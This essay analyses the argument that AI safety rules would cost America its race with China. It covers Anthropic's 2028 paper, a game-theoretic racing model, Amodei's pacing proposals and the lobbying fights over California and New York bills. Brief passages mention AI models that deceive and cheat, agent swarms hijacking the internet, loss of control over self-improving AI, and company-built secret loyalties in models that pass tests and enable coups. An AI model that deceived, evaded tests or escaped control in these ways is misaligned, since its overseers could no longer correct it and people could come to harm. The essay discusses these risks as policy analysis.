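A person can believe that America must stay ahead of China and still want safety rules, as Anthropic does. Its paper *2028*, released in May 2026, argues that democracies must lead in AI, and shortly afterward Amodei proposed compulsory testing. The company expects AI by 2028 that could alter the balance of power between nations, and it estimates the current American lead at several months or more.

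It also gives one of the better arguments for premise 5. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, which has limited their control. Powerful AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. This is close to Caplan's fear of a tyranny that nothing could end, but here the danger comes from losing the race rather than from the rules.

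The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set rules and norms for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China may gain the overall advantage by putting AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether China can get American chips and copy American models. Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in data centres abroad and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The paper recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It doesn't recommend weakening safety rules to stay ahead.

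Anthropic also argues that a longer American lead would make caution easier, whereas the usual argument is that safety rules would shorten the lead. If Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of losing. On this view, premise 2 is a reason to lengthen the lead as well as a reason to worry about rules.

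This position is consistent, but it depends on the export controls working. If they fail and the lead stays short, then by Anthropic's own reasoning safety rules will be much harder to pass, and the paper doesn't say how much delay would then be acceptable. The company also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

A critic on the right, writing in The Daily Wire, shares the goal of beating China but accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulations that would protect its market position. The critic would rather spread AI widely through the economy than put frontier models under a strict safety regime. The accusation misdescribes the paper's three recommendations, none of which is a domestic safety rule. It is a fairer description of what Anthropic wants overall, given Amodei's proposal the following month.

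### Four meanings of winning

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won. Arbel and Tokson, who disagree with the company on much else, make the same objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison may have won that race, but winning didn't give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is only as important as electricity, coming second for a while may not matter much.

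People who talk about winning mean at least four different things, and each of them is a reason to oppose different rules.

| Version | What winning means | Rules it tells against most |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Getting there first and staying ahead for good | Pacing, a pause or a ban by one country |
| Military advantage | Having better weapons, intelligence and cyber tools than China | A pause or ban, and tests that hold up the armed forces |
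| Standards and markets | Getting the world to build on American models and chips | Rules that stop companies publishing weights |
| Adoption | Putting AI to work throughout the economy | Burdens on the businesses that use AI |

**Recursive self-improvement** is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, described this on PBS as one of several possible futures. He said the first country to get there could have an "enduring advantage" and would take "a heck of a lot", if not quite everything.

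A short lead might suddenly become valuable if AI research speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and the military and economic value of the three-month lead could be far greater.

In this version of the argument, even a brief delay is dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment, which is a strong reason for one country not to pause alone. The argument is weaker against tests that only control public release, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. It hardly applies to disclosure requirements. A treaty would slow China too, so the worry would be cheating.

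Arbel and Tokson doubt that the first country to reach recursive self-improvement would keep its lead. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think chips, factories and electricity would limit how fast AI could improve itself. They expect China's systems to catch up once they enter the same cycle. Anthropic expects the lead to last, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, which help them build better models. If Anthropic is right, getting there first matters a great deal. But an unaligned system would also be most dangerous in that case, which makes premise 1 stronger and premise 5 more doubtful.

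A temporary lead in AI can give a country a **military advantage**. Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that dominance in AI is critical for military defence, according to The Blaze's *Full pedal to the metal*. Anthropic argues that within weeks a government could be using a new ability to find targets or break into computer systems, which would make even a few months' lead useful in a war.

Hegseth's memo calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, so anything that delayed a release would delay the military's access too. But lawmakers could let the armed forces and other defenders use a model before the public does. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. One of them used it to fix more security bugs in Firefox in a month than it had fixed in all of 2025. A pause in training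 would be a more serious problem, because there would be no new models to give the military early.

Arbel and Tokson add that weapons technology tends to spread, so only conquest or something close to it would make a temporary military lead permanent. They also think many of China's nuclear systems would be hard to disable with a cyberattack. These points weaken hopes of final victory, but they are less reassuring about a war in which China has the better AI, which most people who make the military argument fear.

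The Action Plan puts most of its emphasis on **standards and markets**. If businesses and governments around the world build on American models and chips, the United States gains income and influence that a rival would find hard to take away. The plan says open-weight models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win, which are owning that open ecosystem and reaching superintelligence first. He thinks China is already ahead in open models, and notes that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

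This version of the argument is strongest against rules that require a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because they would in effect forbid open-weight releases. It is much weaker against paperwork requirements. How much a lead in downloads is worth is unclear. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Arbel and Tokson think customers switch easily between models based on price and convenience. If so, an American company that released a model late would lose some sales but could still compete, and releasing it early wouldn't keep Chinese companies out of the market.

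**Adoption** matters because even the best model does little for an economy that doesn't use it. The Action Plan says the main bottleneck is that large organisations, especially in fields such as healthcare, are slow to adopt AI. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

On this version of the argument, the laws to worry about are those that burden hospitals, banks and schools, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A rule for the few companies that train frontier models affects a hospital only if it delays those companies' models, raises their prices or makes them unavailable. Some rules might even help. The White House lists distrust of AI, complicated regulation and the lack of clear standards for managing AI's risks among the causes of slow adoption. A safety test that hospitals trusted could therefore speed up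 adoption even if it delayed the model's release.

### How much delay is too much

For versions that depend on having the best models, the dispute comes down to a sum in months:

**new lead = old lead − delay to American firms + slowdown passed on to China + gain from better security**

The old lead is the number of months by which the best American models would be ahead of the best Chinese ones without the rule. It has to use a particular measure, since a country can be further ahead in one ability than in another, and the same date as the new lead. If China is already catching up for other reasons, critics shouldn't blame the rule for that part of the loss.

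The delay is how much later American companies reach a given level of capability because of the rule, which is different from the rule's cost in money. Scott Alexander gave a low estimate of the cost of safety testing in Astral Codex Ten. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replied that evaluators can't work separately from everyone else in a company, so "coordination friction" slows down development as a whole. Alexander answered that he had already multiplied his estimate by ten to allow for complexity, staff and delay. Both sides agree that the estimate should include friction, but they disagree about how large it is.

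If a test holds up each release by a fixed time while the company keeps developing its next model, the delay needn't grow, whereas a rule that slows research itself makes the delay longer every year. Pacing or pausing development therefore causes a much longer delay than testing finished models, even if the test looks burdensome to the company undergoing it.

The slowdown passed on to China is how many months Chinese companies fall behind their own schedule because American companies have slowed down. Chinese developers learn from American papers and products and train models on American outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic, which counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies.

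Competitors can also benefit from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computation reasoning before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew the approach was worth pursuing, and China's DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If China only copied American models after a fixed interval, any American delay would delay China equally and the lead wouldn't shrink, but if China made all its own discoveries, an American delay wouldn't slow it at all.

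The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Researchers had speculated about models like o1 for years, so DeepSeek might have built one anyway. Arbel and Tokson also point to advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft, where leads have lasted for decades because the knowledge is hard to copy. A treaty would slow China more directly, by requiring it to slow down. For the race objection, this is the main difference between a treaty and a pause by the United States alone.

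The last term, the gain from better security, is the time a rule adds to the lead by making American models harder to steal or copy. A rule that required companies to protect their weights or detect distillation could do this. Supporters should count only the time the rule itself adds. Tighter chip controls may lengthen the lead, but the United States could adopt them without any safety rule, so any time they add belongs in the old lead.

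If better security keeps China from copying American models, China will have to rely more on its own research. An American slowdown will then slow China down less.

Because the last two terms are positive, a rule could in principle lengthen the lead. Astral Codex Ten expects the effect of current safety proposals to be so small that "even the sign is uncertain".

The race objection succeeds against a rule only if the rule leaves the country with a smaller lead than it needs. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to settle everything might want a lead of enough months to get there first and make the system safe before using it. A military planner might want enough time to prepare defences before China has the same abilities. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity may see no need for a lead. A lead in the best models is the wrong measure for adoption and much of the competition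 over standards, where a critic would have to show that a rule reduces use or sales.

A very small lead can also weaken the objection. If America's lead is already smaller than it needs to be, a safety rule may make matters worse, but removing the rule won't be enough to win.

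## The case for rules despite both objections

Supporters of safety rules disagree about why the race objection fails. Some say there is no race to lose. Others say racing is what makes advanced AI dangerous. Amodei accepts that America has to stay ahead of China, but thinks it can give up part of its lead for safety. These views are in tension, since the first treats the lead as a modest advantage and the last treats it as vital, but a critic who refutes one of them still has to answer the others.

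### Whether there is a race

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI has a finish line, in response to the White House's comparison with the space race, which ended when one country put a flag on the Moon. America and China will both keep adding AI capabilities, some of them dangerous, and a country that is ahead one year may be behind the next.

They also think the leader's speed helps the follower. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Theft could also help a follower. Private companies keep their AI models in data centres that are easier to break into than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets, and a company in a hurry has less time for security.

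Their other main point is that believing in a race can start one. International relations scholars call this a **security dilemma**. One state takes measures to protect itself, a rival sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted a fight. The Americans running a programme to reach superintelligence first might consider it purely defensive. Chinese officials couldn't be sure of that and would probably speed up too. Americans would then cite the Chinese programme as proof that the race had been real all along.

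AI may be especially prone to this. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out, inspectors can count planes and missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure what a rival's AI can do. Each side has to guess, and frightened people guess high. The three authors think a race to superintelligence would carry three risks:

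- The United States could lose it.
- It could cause a war. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and a state that feared falling behind might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war.
- People could lose control of the winning system, in which case it wouldn't matter which country had built it.

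They are unsure about the second risk. Leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless software. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim depends partly on what China is doing, which could change. If he is right, though, American efforts to win the supposed race might push China into racing.

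Abiri argues that dropping safety rules wouldn't help a country even if the rivalry is real. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and breaks it into three claims, all of which he thinks are false: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that fewer rules mean faster innovation, and that the result is better national security. He argues that AI abilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, and that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He expects a lack of oversight to lead to more cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If every country accepts the Regulation Sacrifice, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title.

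Abiri's argument about security is weaker than he suggests. If AI abilities spread within months, an American rule can't keep them from terrorists for long either, because a Chinese company may publish a model with the same abilities. His argument is stronger for rules that other countries copy, and for accidents at American companies, which American law can prevent whatever China does. His claim about innovation also relies on research into environmental rules, such as those on car emissions, and the findings may not apply to frontier models.

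The best answer to all these writers is that the AI race could have a finish line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which one country pulls further and further ahead through recursive self-improvement. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons, a missile defence that works, or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and so can force everyone else to shut down their AI programmes. Leaks matter less in this scenario because the lead grows faster than secrets escape. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the paper quotes, calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

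But the doctrine depends on the winner staying in control of what it has built. Astral Codex Ten argued in an older post that this is unlikely in the cases where winning matters most. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas a country without the best stealth bomber has a slightly worse one. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it improved itself extremely fast, and then nobody would have time to test and correct each version before the next one arrived. So people who dismiss worries about alignment because they think AI is an ordinary technology can't also say that a short delay would be a disaster.

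This argument works against some politicians, but it leaves out a middle case. AI might improve itself over a year or two, which is fast enough for a few months' lead to matter and slow enough for careful people to use the time well. Amodei seems to expect roughly this.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical version of the claim that racing causes the danger. It uses a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

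Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anything between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Taken literally, Bessent's remark about there being no day after tomorrow would put *e* at roughly 1. The other important number is *µ*. Skill mostly decides the race when *µ* is high, but a team can win by cutting corners when it is low.

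The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to the team, because with probability *s* it swaps a rival's success for its own. The gain is therefore ε*se*/*µ*.
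- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

***se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)**

The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*, because safety can't exceed 1. Adding more teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

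If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the lower its capability, the more risk it takes.

If every team has full information, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second-best team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth doing if the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, again capped at 1.

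With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always helps. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. It is always safest for teams to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

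The formula Δ/*e* is most relevant to the argument about China. It sets the leader's level of safety as its lead, Δ, divided by its enmity, *e*, or how much it hates to lose. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it is 70%. Anthropic is therefore right, in this model, that a longer lead makes caution easier. But politicians who describe a Chinese victory as the end of everything raise the enmity, which offsets the safety gained from the lead.

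These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out fuzzy information, different levels of enmity between teams, uncertainty about how safe a system is, and how teams respond to each other over time. Other simplifications matter at least as much here. The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, which Arbel and Tokson deny, and that safety always slows development. It includes no government or enforceable agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements as a way out of the race. And because enmity is the same in both directions, the model can't represent the belief that a Chinese success would be worse for the world than an American one.

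In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the model's own terms to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because all of them would prefer some other arrangement. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, for example, or enforce an agreement on just one thing, such as publishing safety research. This is a good reason to doubt that the worst outcomes are inevitable. It also supports some kind of rule, since rivals who would all gain from an agreement still need a way to enforce it.

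Newer models treat information differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research itself creates a danger that all the firms share, and rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, probably because the teams in the older model choose once and can't make deals, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Firms that would hold back as long as their rival did the same need to see what the rival is doing.

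*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make riskier choices. This is weak evidence because the race was short and artificial, risky choices endangered only the player who made them, and the finding came from exploratory analysis. If the finding holds for countries, a large American lead could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

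One argument against racing applies whether or not anyone wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, compares the most capable AI that a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. The developer is safe as long as the second stays above the first. Safety research raises the second, but racing raises the first faster, so researchers get less time with the systems at each level of capability and reach the next level knowing less than they would have at a slower pace.

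How much less depends on whether the extra time is useful. Amodei thinks it would have been nearly useless a few years ago.

### Slowing down by less than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

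Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

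His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
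2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this may be illegal now.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

The second step has a limit, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the "China clause". Until China agrees to slow down too, democracies may slow by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is close to the racing model, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, writing that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that a country that has raced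 to build up a lead may not want to give it up, and that China may not stay passive in the meantime.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could mostly go further. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused by carelessness. On China, Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills on chips.

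Amodei also gave figures for the speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

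Two weeks is short even compared with the three-to-six-month lead that Bessent estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model could add up over several generations if Chinese companies didn't wait as well. Each wait would delay progress by less than its full length, though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Leavy, by contrast,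 thinks any slowdown is a gift to China.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". China might lead in factory robots while America leads in cyber defence, and a higher benchmark score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape its makers when he writes about safety, but as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when he writes about China. And he adds that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that its chance to take Taiwan is running out, and so provoke an attack. The first objection is fair to Amodei's essay but less fair to Anthropic, whose paper *2028* does explain how a government could use AI for surveillance and war. The inconsistency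 is harder to answer. Amodei can say that both dangers are possible, but he doesn't say which is more likely, and the size of the lead worth defending depends on that.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries less about the pace than about who sets it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, sit beside its staff and earn perhaps a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the auditor failed to stop. He also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing Amodei wants the government to require.

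Amodei has partly met this criticism by putting the evaluators into his proposed law, and his position on liability exposes Anthropic along with everyone else. But a law alone wouldn't solve the problem of pay. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the proposals, has a different complaint. Anthropic says it leads a "race to the top" in which other companies copy its good practices, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that doing both is a bad deal if the safest company's practices still aren't safe enough.

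### Power without rules

Someone has to decide how fast AI develops, which raises the liberty objection again. The direct reply is that a world without safety rules may not be free, because AI could give enormous power to a few executives or officials even without a treaty or regulator.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. Highly capable AI could do their jobs and remove that protection. The authors describe three ways it might happen, even in an established democracy:

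- A head of state or a general replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- The leaders of an AI company build a secret loyalty into their models, which pass the usual tests and then go into military use.
- A small group has sole access to AI that far outmatches everyone else at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to China, but here the danger is domestic. That danger is speculative, since nobody has attempted such a coup and current models couldn't carry one out alone. Thiel's world state is also speculative, and it would require many governments to give up their sovereignty, while a coup would have to succeed in only one country.

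The risk of dictatorship at home also complicates the race objection. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators", and Amadori and colleagues say it isn't clear that a state that won the race could remain stable internally. A country that gave up oversight to beat an authoritarian rival might give its own president the same kind of power.

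The obvious reply is that safety rules give the state the same tools. Two of the three routes to a coup can run through the government. An agency that inspects every frontier model knows a great deal about the country's most powerful technology, and officials might demand favours for approving a release, which could include a model loyal to the president. Expensive rules might also drive out all but a few companies, which would be easier to control than many. People who distrust the state can worry about this without thinking well of AI executives.

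But laws can also bind officials. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary on Amodei's June essay, Amodei also proposed limits on autonomous weapons inside the country, stronger privacy protections, restrictions on companies that sell personal data, safeguards on how the government uses AI, and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. A libertarian could support all of these and still oppose a power to block releases. Someone who rejects every AI rule for the sake of liberty has to explain what would stop the government from using AI however it liked.

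The two arguments for rules can support conflicting policies. The racing model implies that fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging rivals to merge. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent suppliers of military AI and wide access to frontier systems, so that nobody has sole control. A single national project would end the domestic race but create the monopoly that a coup would need. Disclosure laws and outside audits that look for secret loyalties avoid this conflict, because they don't reduce the number of companies much. Pacing might avoid it too, since it slows several companies without merging them. However, companies that can agree on a pace may also collude on other things.

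## How the objections have been used against particular bills and proposals

Technology companies warned about China long before anyone proposed a safety rule for frontier models. In April 2018, when Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress after a data leak, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the answer he had prepared in case anyone asked about splitting up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." During the hearing, Senator Dan Sullivan invited him to agree that nobody could have built Facebook in China. Zuckerberg replied that there were "some very strong Chinese internet companies", according to the Office of Senator Sullivan's *Senator Sullivan 5 Questions to Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*.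 A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the power of American companies should also consider the Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up".

The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter regulation of large technology companies, traces how the argument spread. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper claiming that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar claim in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to or funded by big technology companies. The following year the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill. Congress passed none of these bills.

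Beijing, meanwhile, was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition law, so Chinese companies weren't as free as the argument implied. The lobby group's one good point was that limits on mergers would bind American companies and not their foreign rivals. But that is true of almost any national law, so the same argument could easily be made against privacy rules and then AI rules.

### California's SB 1047

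The first big fight over an AI safety rule came in 2024. California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. They would also have had to be able to switch off any model they controlled. The bill also required outside audits, so it was considerably stricter than the disclosure law California eventually passed.

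Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener on 2 August. The firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. It warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. Much of the letter is about narrower problems, and several of these were real:

- Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might do and how likely their precautions were to fail. Nobody can know this precisely. The firm expected lawyers to respond by listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates useless.
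- A start-up that modified a large open-weight model could come under the law however little it had spent.
- A new state agency could change the thresholds from 2027, with no limits on how it did so.
- Auditors would have no agreed standards for judging whether a model was safe.

Later that month, Wiener accepted amendments that addressed some of the critics' specific objections. They replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, dropped the new agency and left a board to oversee developers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the final bill covered modified models only if the modifications cost at least $10 million. Anthropic had asked for many of these amendments, and afterwards it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

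The letter is weaker on China. Andreessen Horowitz warned of losing developers to "other states and countries—including China". Its evidence was that companies such as Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters out of California, and that Apple and Meta were holding back AI products from the EU. These examples support a worry that companies will move to Texas or release products late in places with strict rules, but they don't suggest that an American AI company would move to China to avoid an audit.

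OpenAI (2024) made a different argument in a letter of 21 August. It supported the bill's aim but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that a single set of federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Wiener replied the same day that the company hadn't criticised any particular provision (Office of Senator Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing the safety plans. It didn't say that the plans would cost too much or take too long.

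OpenAI did support some legislation. It had endorsed a Senate bill to give the federal AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, and it thought states could reasonably pass laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also accepted a role for AI regulation, but it called SB 1047 premature and thought the bill would duplicate federal work.

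Not all national security experts shared these worries. Wiener's supporters included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill.

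Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention China. He mainly objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that depended on how and where people used a system. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

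Newsom began his message vetoing SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But he didn't cite the race with China as a reason for the veto, even though the bill's opponents had relied heavily on that objection. It may have influenced him more than his message shows.

### State laws and the attempts to block them

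In 2025 politicians in Washington used the argument against state AI laws in general. On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he contrasted American innovation with European-style regulation. Sam Altman, a witness, told him that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership.

Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The ban covered discrimination and deepfake laws as well as safety rules. Supporters said that companies couldn't comply with fifty different sets of rules and still beat China.

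The liberty objection worked against the moratorium's supporters, because someone who distrusts central power has a reason to dislike both a federal AI regulator and a federal ban on state AI regulation. Republican governors and several Republican senators didn't want Washington to take power from the states, and Senator Marsha Blackburn feared it would weaken state laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

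In August 2025, while California was working on SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom again. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* called consistent federal guidelines the best way to "maintain America's edge over the PRC". The company didn't ask Newsom to block the bill, but suggested that California count a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The suggestion was a practical way to avoid duplicate work, and SB 53 similarly lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal standard for incident reports. Newsom signed the law exactly a year after his veto, even though it still singles out the largest models.

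New York's legislature had passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that June, which would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Leading the Future, a political group with money from Andreessen Horowitz, said that such state laws would slow American progress and help China win. Governor Hochul negotiated the ban on risky releases out of the final text and cut the maximum fines, leaving mostly disclosure requirements.

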